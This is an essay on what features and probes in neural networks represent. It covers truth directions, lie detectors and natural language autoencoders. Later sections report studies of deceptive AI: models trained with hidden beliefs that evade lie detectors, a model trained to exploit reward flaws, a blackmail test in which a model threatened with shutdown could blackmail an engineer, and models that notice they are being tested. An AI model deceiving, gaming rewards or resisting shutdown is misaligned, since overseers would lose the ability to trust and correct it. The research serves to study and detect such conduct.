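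The linear probes recovered the layout of the places, and more complex probes did little better. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole regions out of the training data, the probes tended to place those regions in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. This suggests that the model has a rough layout of its own and the probe learns from its labels how to convert that layout into latitude and longitude. On theories like Shea's, the likeness between the model's layout and the real one would count towards what the model represents only if the model used its layout, and the probes don't show that it does.

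Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested the role of structure more directly in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 prompts containing small text grids, each followed by a word for the marked position, such as "left". The models then had to name positions in new grids, sometimes with words that had not appeared in the examples. Patel and Pavlick ran similar tests for compass directions and for colours written as numerical codes.

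In the rotated worlds, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space, so each word applied to a new position but the relations between the words stayed the same. In the random worlds, they assigned the words arbitrarily. The largest GPT-3 model could extend the examples to new words in the normal and rotated worlds, but not in the random ones. It can't have relied only on the words' usual meanings, because these were wrong in the rotated worlds.

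If the examples show that "north" goes with the right side of the grid and "east" with the bottom, someone who knows how the four words are related can work out that "south" goes with the left and "west" with the top. Without examples, there are eight ways to match the four words to the four sides while keeping the same neighbours and opposites. One example reduces these to two, and a second example, of a neighbouring direction, leaves one. The model's success in rotated worlds is therefore good evidence that it has the relations between directions, but it also shows that those relations don't determine which way is north; in these experiments, the examples in the prompt determined it.

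### Why structure alone is cheap

Even a structure that can match the world in only one way faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning we know only that its parts stand in some relations with a certain pattern. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many parts it has.

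We can assign one of three spoons to each of the vectors for Oslo, Rome and Cairo, then define a relation that holds between two spoons whenever the first spoon's city is north of the second's. Under this relation, the spoons have the same structure as the map. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, then any three things have this structure, so a match in structure is no reason to say that the vectors are about cities rather than spoons.

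Lewis replied that some relations are better candidates than others. "Is north of" picks out a real similarity between the pairs it applies to, while the relation between the spoons is just a list of pairs. According to Lewis, the correct interpretation of a language has to fit how people use it and, as far as possible, assign natural properties and relations to its words.

This excludes the spoons, but it can leave more than one candidate. In the earlier example, "is older than" was about as natural as "is north of" and also fitted all the sentences. Such coincidences are less likely with more objects. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used 17,381 of Gurnee and Tegmark's American places. Probably no natural relation other than a spatial one would fit that many places in the same way.

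Naturalness also seems to favour rabbits over undetached rabbit parts. It helps less in choosing between cats and cat-shaped things, because shapes are arguably at least as natural as species. The properties that are natural in physics or biology also may not be the ones that matter for a network, which may respond to textures that people can't see.

### Whether models converge on one structure

If different networks arrived at the same structure independently, we might think it came from the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares training data to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

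Their main test used images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, then the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or 1.6 matches out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap between the models is noise or a real difference.

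They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. They considered networks that learn which observations tend to occur together, and showed that under certain conditions the dot product of the vectors for *a* and *b* approaches the following quantity, plus a constant:

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ]

For example, if two events each occur in 10% of time windows and occur together in 4%, the quantity is log(0.04 / 0.01), or log 4. The proof assumes that each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that different events never produce the same image or the same sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and so do two sentences, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same dot products.

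This proof also illustrates Quine's problem. The mapping from each event to its matching image or sentence is a proxy function. It doesn't change how often things occur together, so the dot products are the same for all three and can't determine whether the vectors represent the events or the sentences. Huh and colleagues allow that an "event" may be only an index for observations, with no further physical meaning.

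### The statistical challenge

Three studies from 2026 disagree about how much networks converge. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can appear more similar by chance. Some similarity measures rise with the number of neurons in a layer, even for unrelated activations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper networks have more chances to produce a high score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 scores, while two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

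To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their own captions, then repeated the analysis. They counted only the similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely reached. If the original score was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.4, the corrected score was (0.5 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares all the similarities between inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for the measure based on ten nearest neighbours. They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in the distances between those inputs.

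Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the agreement about neighbours. Among only 1,024 images, a photograph of a car may have few other cars to match. Among millions, its nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car at the same angle, while the nearest neighbour of its caption in a language model can be a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the number of pairs from 1,024 to 15 million, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score was stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the data. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

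Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies conflict partly because they apply different standards. Correcting the highest score over all layers can remove a trend that remains when researchers compare fixed layers, so wider convergence is still possible. They also attribute at least part of the fall in Koepke and colleagues' scores to a stricter test, because the ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. The stricter test can't explain the whole fall, though, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

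### Translation without a dictionary

Structure can be enough to match one model's vectors with another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to translate between models that turn whole texts into vectors, without using vectors for the same text from both models. The translator was trained on vectors for a million texts from one model and a million different texts from the other. Training rewarded it for producing vectors that another network could not distinguish from real ones, for recovering the original vector after translating it there and back, and for preserving the similarities between texts.

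They then compared each translated vector with about 8,000 others to see whether the closest was the one for the same text. For texts like those used in training, it was in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were easy because the two models' vectors matched almost perfectly before translation. For several others, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, so the translator must have found a common structure. The translator was less reliable on medical records, where accuracy for one pair of models was only 1%.

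Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe a similar result for images and words. Without any labelled examples, a program labelled 51.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10% by chance, by matching only the similarities among the pictures to those among the words. This partly answers the worry about Abdou and colleagues' tests, which started with the correct pairing, but people had already selected the ten labels the program chose from.

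### Agreement and reference

A translator of this kind pairs vectors with vectors. If two models both had a vector for undetached rabbit parts, the translation between them would be just as accurate as if both had a vector for rabbits. Reinterpreting both models with the same proxy function would also leave every translation unchanged.

Ramidi and Scharp add that a shared structure can include things that don't exist. The English word "dragon" and its Portuguese equivalent have similar positions among words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons have a similar position among other pictures. So a match in structure isn't enough to show that a vector refers to anything. They accept that models share a structure, but reject the claim that this structure represents the fundamental structure of reality.

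Landau and Keren suggest that a stronger version of the hypothesis would compare what the activations do in particular tasks, as well as how similar they are. This could show whether two models use a state in the same way, which matters for theories that rely on function.

Agreement between models is more informative when they have different kinds of input. The inputs of a vision model that receives only pixels and a language model that receives only text share no letters or textures. If both models put cats near other animals and far from cars, a likely explanation is that people photographed and wrote about the same animals. This is evidence that the models' states carry information about something beyond pixels and words. It also counts against explaining the shared arrangement by spelling, as Ronge and colleagues explained the "coffee" feature. Given Koepke and colleagues' results, the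 evidence is better for broad categories than for fine distinctions. People also chose what to photograph and describe, so some of the agreement may come from human interests rather than from divisions that exist independently of them.

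## The direction that separates true from false sentences

Researchers can often find a direction in a language model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones. If the direction represents truth, it could serve as a lie detector. For example, if a chatbot wrote that a file was safe to delete while its activations fell on the false side, a monitor could warn the user. But people usually believe true sentences and write them often, so the direction might instead represent something else that true sentences have in common.

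### Directions from labelled sentences

Researchers usually find this direction by training a probe on the activations at the last token of sentences labelled true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Ghana". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) introduced a simpler method, which subtracts the average activations of the false sentences from those of the true ones. If the false average were (1, 2) and the true average were (3, 5), the direction would be (2, 3).

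Marks and Tegmark gave three kinds of evidence that language models represent truth along directions. The activations for true and false sentences formed visibly separate groups when plotted. Probes trained on one set of sentences also worked on others. Finally, Marks and Tegmark could make a model treat false statements as true, and vice versa, by changing its activations.

Researchers can only use sentences that they can label true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that nobody can label "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity". The sentences therefore have to be about settled matters, and the true ones are also sentences that scientists accept, most Westerners believe and anyone can confirm online. A probe could score well by detecting any of these properties instead of truth.

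The table compares truth with four other properties that the direction might represent. In its hypothetical example, the researchers copied their true sentences from an encyclopedia and made up the false ones, so the two sets also differ in style.

| What the direction might represent | "Paris isn't in Ghana" | A popular myth, repeated by someone who believes it | "Trust me, the Earth is flat", said by a character who believes it |
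|---|---|---|---|
| true | high | low | low |
| widely believed | high | high | low |
| likely to be written | low | high | high |
| endorsed by whoever is speaking | high | high | high |
| written like an encyclopedia | low | low | low |

### A method without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to avoid labels by using the fact that exactly one of the two answers to a yes-or-no question is true. For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text answering "Yes" and one answering "No". To stop a probe from simply detecting the last word, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

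The probe gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training makes the following loss as small as possible on average:

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is near 0, which prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
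|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", since it is the same for (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1). Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that sentences joined by "and" could in principle identify the "true" end without labels. This might work because exchanging true and false turns "and" into "or", as with the electronic gate.

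Across ten datasets and five models, the consistency probe was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tested the effect of putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the consistency probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is evidence that the probe doesn't just detect the answer the model is about to give.

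### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that divides the questions into two groups. Let *h* be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* makes the first term [*h* − *h*]², which is 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 too. The probe has the lowest possible loss even though it answers "Yes" to every question with an even number of letters.

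The proof doesn't show that a probe reading along one direction could compute this property, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what such probes learn in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to half the prompts at random and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead sorted the prompts by the added word with 100% accuracy.

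In a less artificial version, the prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. This result looks like the fourth row of the table, but Farquhar and colleagues note another explanation. Alice's opinion and the answer at the end of the prompt both used the word "positive" or "negative", so the probes might only have detected whether the two words matched.

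A third experiment removed the matching words. The prompt gave examples of Alice naming the topics of texts. She dislikes capitalism, so she always gave the wrong topic when a text was about a company. The prompt then presented a new text without her answer. For texts about companies, almost half of the consistency probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The better explanation is that those probes had found what a character would say. Two other methods that need no labels mostly gave the correct topic.

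Probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the model still carried information about the right answers, but the attempt to identify truth by its logical structure failed. Farquhar and colleagues expect that stricter consistency requirements would not help, because a consistent person's beliefs also satisfy them. A language model may represent the beliefs of many political groups or famous people, because doing so is useful for predicting what they write.

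### Sentences with "not"

Probes trained on labelled sentences can also fail on sentences with negation. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a method that another team had trained and tested on sentences without negation, such as "Penguins can fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this.

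The errors depended on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts at each layer of a model and tested them on the negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the simple facts, but on the negated ones they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes also worked on the negated facts.

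*Represented but misread* (2026) found the same reversal in two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before they were trained to be assistants. It infers that the direction encoded whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". On this reading, a high value for "Paris is not in France" is correct because Paris and France do belong together, whereas it would be an error if the direction represented truth. This reading is the better candidate for these models because it explains why the probes were wrong so consistently. Other probes could identify which negated sentences were true, so the information was present, though the models answered "False" to almost everything.

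Negated sentences can help distinguish whether the direction represents truth or mere association, and in the middle layers of some models the evidence favours truth. They can't distinguish truth from common opinion, because nearly everyone who believes that Paris is in France also believes that it isn't in Ghana. Popular myths could, but only if the model has learned that the myths are false. Otherwise, even a state that represents truth would represent the myths as true.

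How a model acquires such a direction also bears on what the direction represents. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The model developed a direction separating true statements from false ones because distinguishing the two kinds of text helped it predict what came next. If function determines content, the direction might represent either that a statement is true or that the text comes from a reliable source. A false statement in an otherwise accurate encyclopedia article would distinguish these possibilities.

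### Truth is not honesty

Even a direction that certainly represented truth might be a poor lie detector. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, a person selling a car that the previous owner crashed might say "I've never had an accident in it", which a truth probe should mark as true. A model can also say something false because it has the facts wrong, which isn't a lie.

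To test a lie detector properly, researchers need models that say the opposite of what they believe, and evidence of what those beliefs are. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs from the reasoning the models write before answering. He compared four detectors: two that read activations, one that uses the probabilities a model gives to possible answers, and one in which another model reads the written reasoning. When prompts told ordinary models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the first three became much less accurate. The detector that reads the reasoning scored 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5, but it had an advantage because Cooney selected beliefs that appear in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model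 believes.

### Conditions for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein consider states that mark sentences as true or false, and propose four conditions under which it is useful to treat such a state as a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things that the model should know from its training.
- Coherence: the readings fit together logically, so that a sentence and its negation get opposite values, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
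- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it decides what to output.

The first three criteria, accuracy, coherence and uniformity, do not exclude every rival interpretation. If a state represented what most Westerners believe, it would still be accurate about settled facts, fairly coherent and much the same across subjects. Marks and Tegmark also found some evidence against uniformity. In some cases, the direction for plain sentences about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. One of their explanations is that a model may represent the truth of several kinds of sentence without having a single state for truth.

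Use is the most informative condition, but the hardest to test. Marks and Tegmark's interventions changed whether a model called a statement true or false. A state meaning "the next word is 'True'" could have the same effect, as with the neuron that adds "John". Herrmann and Levinstein sketch a better kind of test. Someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers shift the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state is affecting advice that doesn't contain the words "true" or "false". Researchers have no general set of tests like this, partly because a false belief can affect behaviour in many ways.

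Their standards are partly practical. They require uniformity because researchers would have little use for a state they had to read differently for every subject, even if the model as a whole tracked the truth. A state can therefore fall short of the conditions and still have "this sentence is true" as its content.

### Logging a system's attitudes

A truth probe evaluates sentences that a researcher supplies. It doesn't show which propositions a model is currently relying on, or how it is using them. Chalmers argues that both matter, because a system can take different attitudes to the same proposition. It could believe that a war has begun, have a war as its goal, or merely suppose that one has begun, to work out what would follow. An internal state that represents only the proposition doesn't distinguish between these attitudes.

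He calls the search for such attitudes propositional interpretability. Its long-term challenge, he proposes, is "thought logging", which means building a system that records a model's most relevant attitudes over time. A neural network's active attitudes would be in its activations, and its inactive ones, such as a belief about Paris that it isn't currently using, would be in its weights. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he allows the log to include states that resemble beliefs and desires in only some ways. In this broad sense, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has a goal of 70 degrees.

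Chalmers compares the task to one that David Lewis described in 1974, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires, and what his words mean, from all the physical facts about him. Researchers studying a language model are in a similar position because they can inspect every number in it.

### Putting activations into words

The closest thing to a thought log so far comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, their method compresses activations and rebuilds them, but the compressed version is a passage of English. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives the activations at a single token and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activations. The loss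 is the squared difference between the original activations *h* and the rebuilt ones:

‖*h* − reconstruction(description)‖²

Training two copies this way alone was unstable, and in early runs the text sometimes became gibberish even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to describe what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor learned to make better use of them. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries.

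The first stage scored 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means recovering them exactly. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not passing information through a code hidden in the wording.

The descriptions have led to findings that researchers could check. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. These mentions led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language.

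But the descriptions also contain false statements about the text, such as quotations that don't appear in it. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several tokens are also more reliable. The researchers established this only for claims about the text, which they could check, and not for claims about what the model believes.

The loss rewards a description for identifying the activations, but a description can do that without being correct, just as a number plate identifies a car without indicating its colour. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built by Chalnev, whose descriptions could pick out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same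 criticism.

The verbaliser might also add conclusions of its own. In one test, an AI agent had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the verbaliser's descriptions and in less than 3% without them. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the same model, so it had the same hidden knowledge. Some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations it received.

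### "I am being tested" or "this resembles a test"

Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one safety test, the model receives information that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run it did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

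To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if a grader judged that any description showed this awareness. By this measure, the model was aware in 16% of a set of tests for destructive coding, where it never mentioned being tested, and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure for real conversations was under 1%.

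The researchers say they can't check these figures directly because the model's true belief is unobservable, so they checked whether the measure changed when the belief should. The measure was higher for tests than for real use. They also steered the model using the difference between a prompt with a statement that the model is being tested and a similar prompt without one. Steering toward the first prompt raised the measure, and steering the other way lowered it. Rewriting eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests never raised the measure and often lowered it, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

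These results are good evidence that the activations carry information about tests that the model often doesn't mention, but they don't show that the content is "I am being tested". A state that represents only how much the text looks like a test would change in the same way, because rewriting a prompt to look ordinary removes both the resemblance to a test and the model's reason for suspicion. Some of the descriptions that the grader counted support this weaker reading. One is "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions), though a question in a student's homework can also have that style. Another is "Consistent with swebench task format".

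A state could also represent testing as a topic. The measure flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. These were false alarms if the state means "I am being tested", but correct if it represents testing as a topic. The table shows cases that would distinguish the three contents, assuming the model has understood its situation.

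| What the state might represent | A user wants help designing a test for AI models | A student asks about a multiple-choice chemistry problem | An everyday request, after the model has learned that the session is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am being tested" | absent | absent | present |
| "this resembles a test" | absent | present | absent |
| testing as a topic | present | absent | present |

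No single column is enough, but the three together give each candidate a different pattern.

Editing the descriptions is another way to separate them. In a small experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector. With this vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random one. Both descriptions were about how someone would score even numbers, so the shared topic can't explain the change. The model's behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A similar edit could change "this is a test" to "this looks like a test but is real". If that changed what the model did in the blackmail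 scenario, it would be evidence for a belief about being tested rather than a response to the scenario's resemblance to a test.

Anthropic's later measure of evaluation awareness counts a transcript if the model treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a real choice. The second condition is like Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% from Opus 5.5 met this standard, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell a belief from a habit, because a model trained on many graded exercises might answer anything that looks like one more carefully without representing that anyone is testing it.

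## Whether there is a fact about what a feature represents

Suppose researchers had a complete record of the image classifier unit that fires at 95 cats and at five foxes in poor light. They would know every weight in the network, every training picture and the effect of every intervention. Philosophers disagree about whether this would settle what the unit represents.

| View | Is the unit's firing at a fox in poor light an error? |
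|---|---|
| use and history fix the content | yes, if training kept the unit's response because it helped label cats |
| researchers choose the content to suit their purposes | it depends on what the researcher wants to explain |
| the content is only as precise as the system's own abilities | unclear, because the network can't tell these foxes from cats |
| one state can have several contents | it may be an error for one content and correct for another |
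| nothing selects one content | there is no fact about this |

### Use and history

Philosophers call a state's content "original" if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Hacohen and Vishne point out in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* that a fuel gauge or a stop sign has no original content, because its meaning depends on the people who make and use it. Dretske, Millikan, Neander and Shea tried to explain how states could have original content, mostly in terms of the states' use and history.

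This approach works well when later layers have one clear use for a state. The "starts with S" direction is an example, since the language model used it for "short" just as it did for other words. The neuron that adds "John" is a harder case, because Millikan's theory and Neander's assign it different contents. More data would not resolve this disagreement, so anyone who thinks the neuron has one determinate content needs an argument for one of the theories.

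Another question is whether a state has any content at all. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that theories of content usually assume that a system already represents things, and explain only which things it represents. In Wu's sense, a state represents something only if it is about something, later processes are sensitive to what it is about, and it can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure for the system itself, not just for an observer. A network's activations might compress regularities in its data without meeting these conditions. If so, "cat" could be the best candidate for a unit's content even though the unit has no content.

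### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks that cognitive science can explain what a system does without mentioning content. The explanation has three parts: the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and what the mechanism's internal states reliably correlate with in normal conditions. She calls content a "gloss" that researchers add to connect the explanation with what their readers want to understand.

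Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, illustrates this with a brain state that occurs in response to faces, face-like shapes and two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a researcher says it represents faces because readers are interested in how people recognise faces. Similarly, someone who wanted to warn users about the wolf classifier might say its state represents snow, while someone studying how it produces labels might say the state represents wolves. Both could agree about how the classifier would respond to any new photograph.

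Egan holds that content could be part of the explanation only if scientists used it to distinguish kinds of states and some natural relation determined it. Heemskerk accepts both conditions but argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in monkeys meets them. Chang and Tsao described each face with 25 numbers for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. Every cell took the dot product of these numbers with its own list of numbers, but some cells responded mainly to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk therefore concludes that the researchers distinguished the cells by content, not by the function they computed.

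Egan could reply that cells with different lists compute different functions. If a face scores 2 for shape and 3 for appearance, a cell with the list (1, 0) outputs 2 and one with (0, 1) outputs 3. Heemskerk answers that we can explain why a cell has its particular list by the features of faces it responds to, but not by mathematics. This is a good reason to mention those features in the explanation, but a weaker reason to mention content, because Egan already includes what the cells' responses reliably occur with.

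Heemskerk argues that this part of Egan's explanation is too broad, because faces also occur with hands, which play no part in recognising a face. To narrow it, researchers should find out what later parts of the brain can read from the cells. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells, but only hypothesised that the brain reads the cells in the same way.

Wu adds that Egan still has to explain which systems are suitable for a gloss. Sparse autoencoders found "coffee" features in networks with random weights, and a researcher could find that label as convenient there as in a trained network. Egan could answer that a random network has no ability that the gloss could help explain.

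### What a system can tell apart

Heemskerk thinks that a state's content needs to be only precise enough to explain what the system does, and that the system's abilities limit what that content could be. On this view, a state need not have a single, perfectly precise content.

This excludes candidates such as "grue", a word philosophers use for things that are green and seen before a certain date, here 2040, or blue and seen after it. Until 2040, anything that looks green also looks grue. But Neander points out that a grue detector would need a clock as well as detectors for green and blue, so a visual system without a clock can't represent grue. The later parts of a system also limit what it can represent. Heemskerk imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A scientist with a clock could use it to detect grue, but the system couldn't if its later neurons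 responded to every rate above 50 as they do to 50.

The image classifier has no ability that distinguishes cats from undetached cat parts. Heemskerk would regard this kind of indeterminacy as harmless, because choosing between the two contents makes no difference to the explanation. The foxes in poor light are a bigger problem. If the network can't tell them from cats, its abilities suggest a content that covers both, such as a certain furry appearance, and the unit makes no error when it fires at a fox. Neander can still allow for errors, because her theory also relies on what the system was supposed to respond to. Limits on a system's abilities are therefore more useful for excluding strange contents than for identifying mistakes.

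Heemskerk also recommends using technical terms that researchers can test. Chang and Tsao defined "shape" by the positions of marked points on the face, but gave no such definition of "face", so Heemskerk treats "face" as a gloss. The label "references to coffee" would also be a gloss until someone specified whether it covered espresso, the letters "coff" or both.

### Several contents at once

Hacohen and Vishne argue that neuroscientists often assign several contents to the same state. Suppose two neurons respond to two properties, *X* and *Y*, as follows:

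- *n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y*
- *n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*

If *X* is 4 and *Y* is 2, the neurons' activations are 3 and 1. Adding them gives *X* and subtracting the second from the first gives *Y*, but neither neuron alone determines either property.

Their main example is a 2013 study by Mante and colleagues, in which monkeys watched moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether they should report the main direction of movement or the main colour. Most of the recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of factors, but the whole group carried information about colour and movement at the same time, along roughly perpendicular directions in the space of its activity.

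Hacohen and Vishne think that representing one thing excludes representing another. They compare representation to legal marriage, which in most countries is possible with only one person at a time, unlike friendship. When green dots move left, a state that represents "red or moving left" is correct, but a state that represents "red" is wrong. A state with the disjunctive content therefore can't also have the content "red".

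A group of neurons could represent colour relative to one function and movement relative to another, just as a person could have one spouse under one country's law and a different spouse under another's. Hacohen and Vishne argue that both functions exist in nature but nothing in nature singles out either, so researchers have to do so by focusing on one at a time. They conclude that the contents neuroscientists assign depend partly on researchers' interests, though they don't extend this conclusion to the contents of thoughts.

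The comparison with marriage seems to support a different conclusion. Both marriages exist even if nobody is considering either country on its own. Likewise, it could be a fact that the neurons represent colour relative to one function and movement relative to the other.

In a network, one can also avoid the difficulty by treating each direction as a separate vehicle, so that (1, 1) represents *X* and (1, −1) represents *Y*. Hacohen and Vishne treat the whole group as the vehicle because each direction requires both neurons, but interpretability researchers already study directions separately. The neuron that adds "John" is a better example of multiple contents, since the same activation indicates something about both the text so far and the next word.

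### No fact that selects one content

Quine and Dennett go further than Egan. A researcher's purpose may make one description more useful, but they think it doesn't reveal any additional fact about what the state represents. Their view is most convincing for "cat" and "undetached cat parts", which no experiment on a single unit could distinguish. It is less convincing for the Othello model, where "disc of the player about to move" was clearly a better reading than "black disc", though Dennett can accept that some readings are better than others.

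If there is no fact about what a unit represents, nothing determines which of its firings are errors. Its firing at a fox is then neither correct nor incorrect, although the network's label for the fox can still be either.

A related view concerns the vehicles of representation rather than their contents. Williams and colleagues note that biologists study both the firing of a neuron and the ion channels that make it fire, without treating only one as the real mechanism. Even if networks can likewise be divided into units in several ways, with no division being the only real one, each unit in each division could have a determinate content.

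### Meaning from relations to other features

According to holism, what a state represents depends on its relations to many other states, so considering features one at a time is a mistake. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* defends a holistic account of how language models capture the meanings of words. Models place words with similar meanings close together in a space. Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that holists have no good way to compare meanings across spaces. The paper replies that two models capture the meaning of "king" in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

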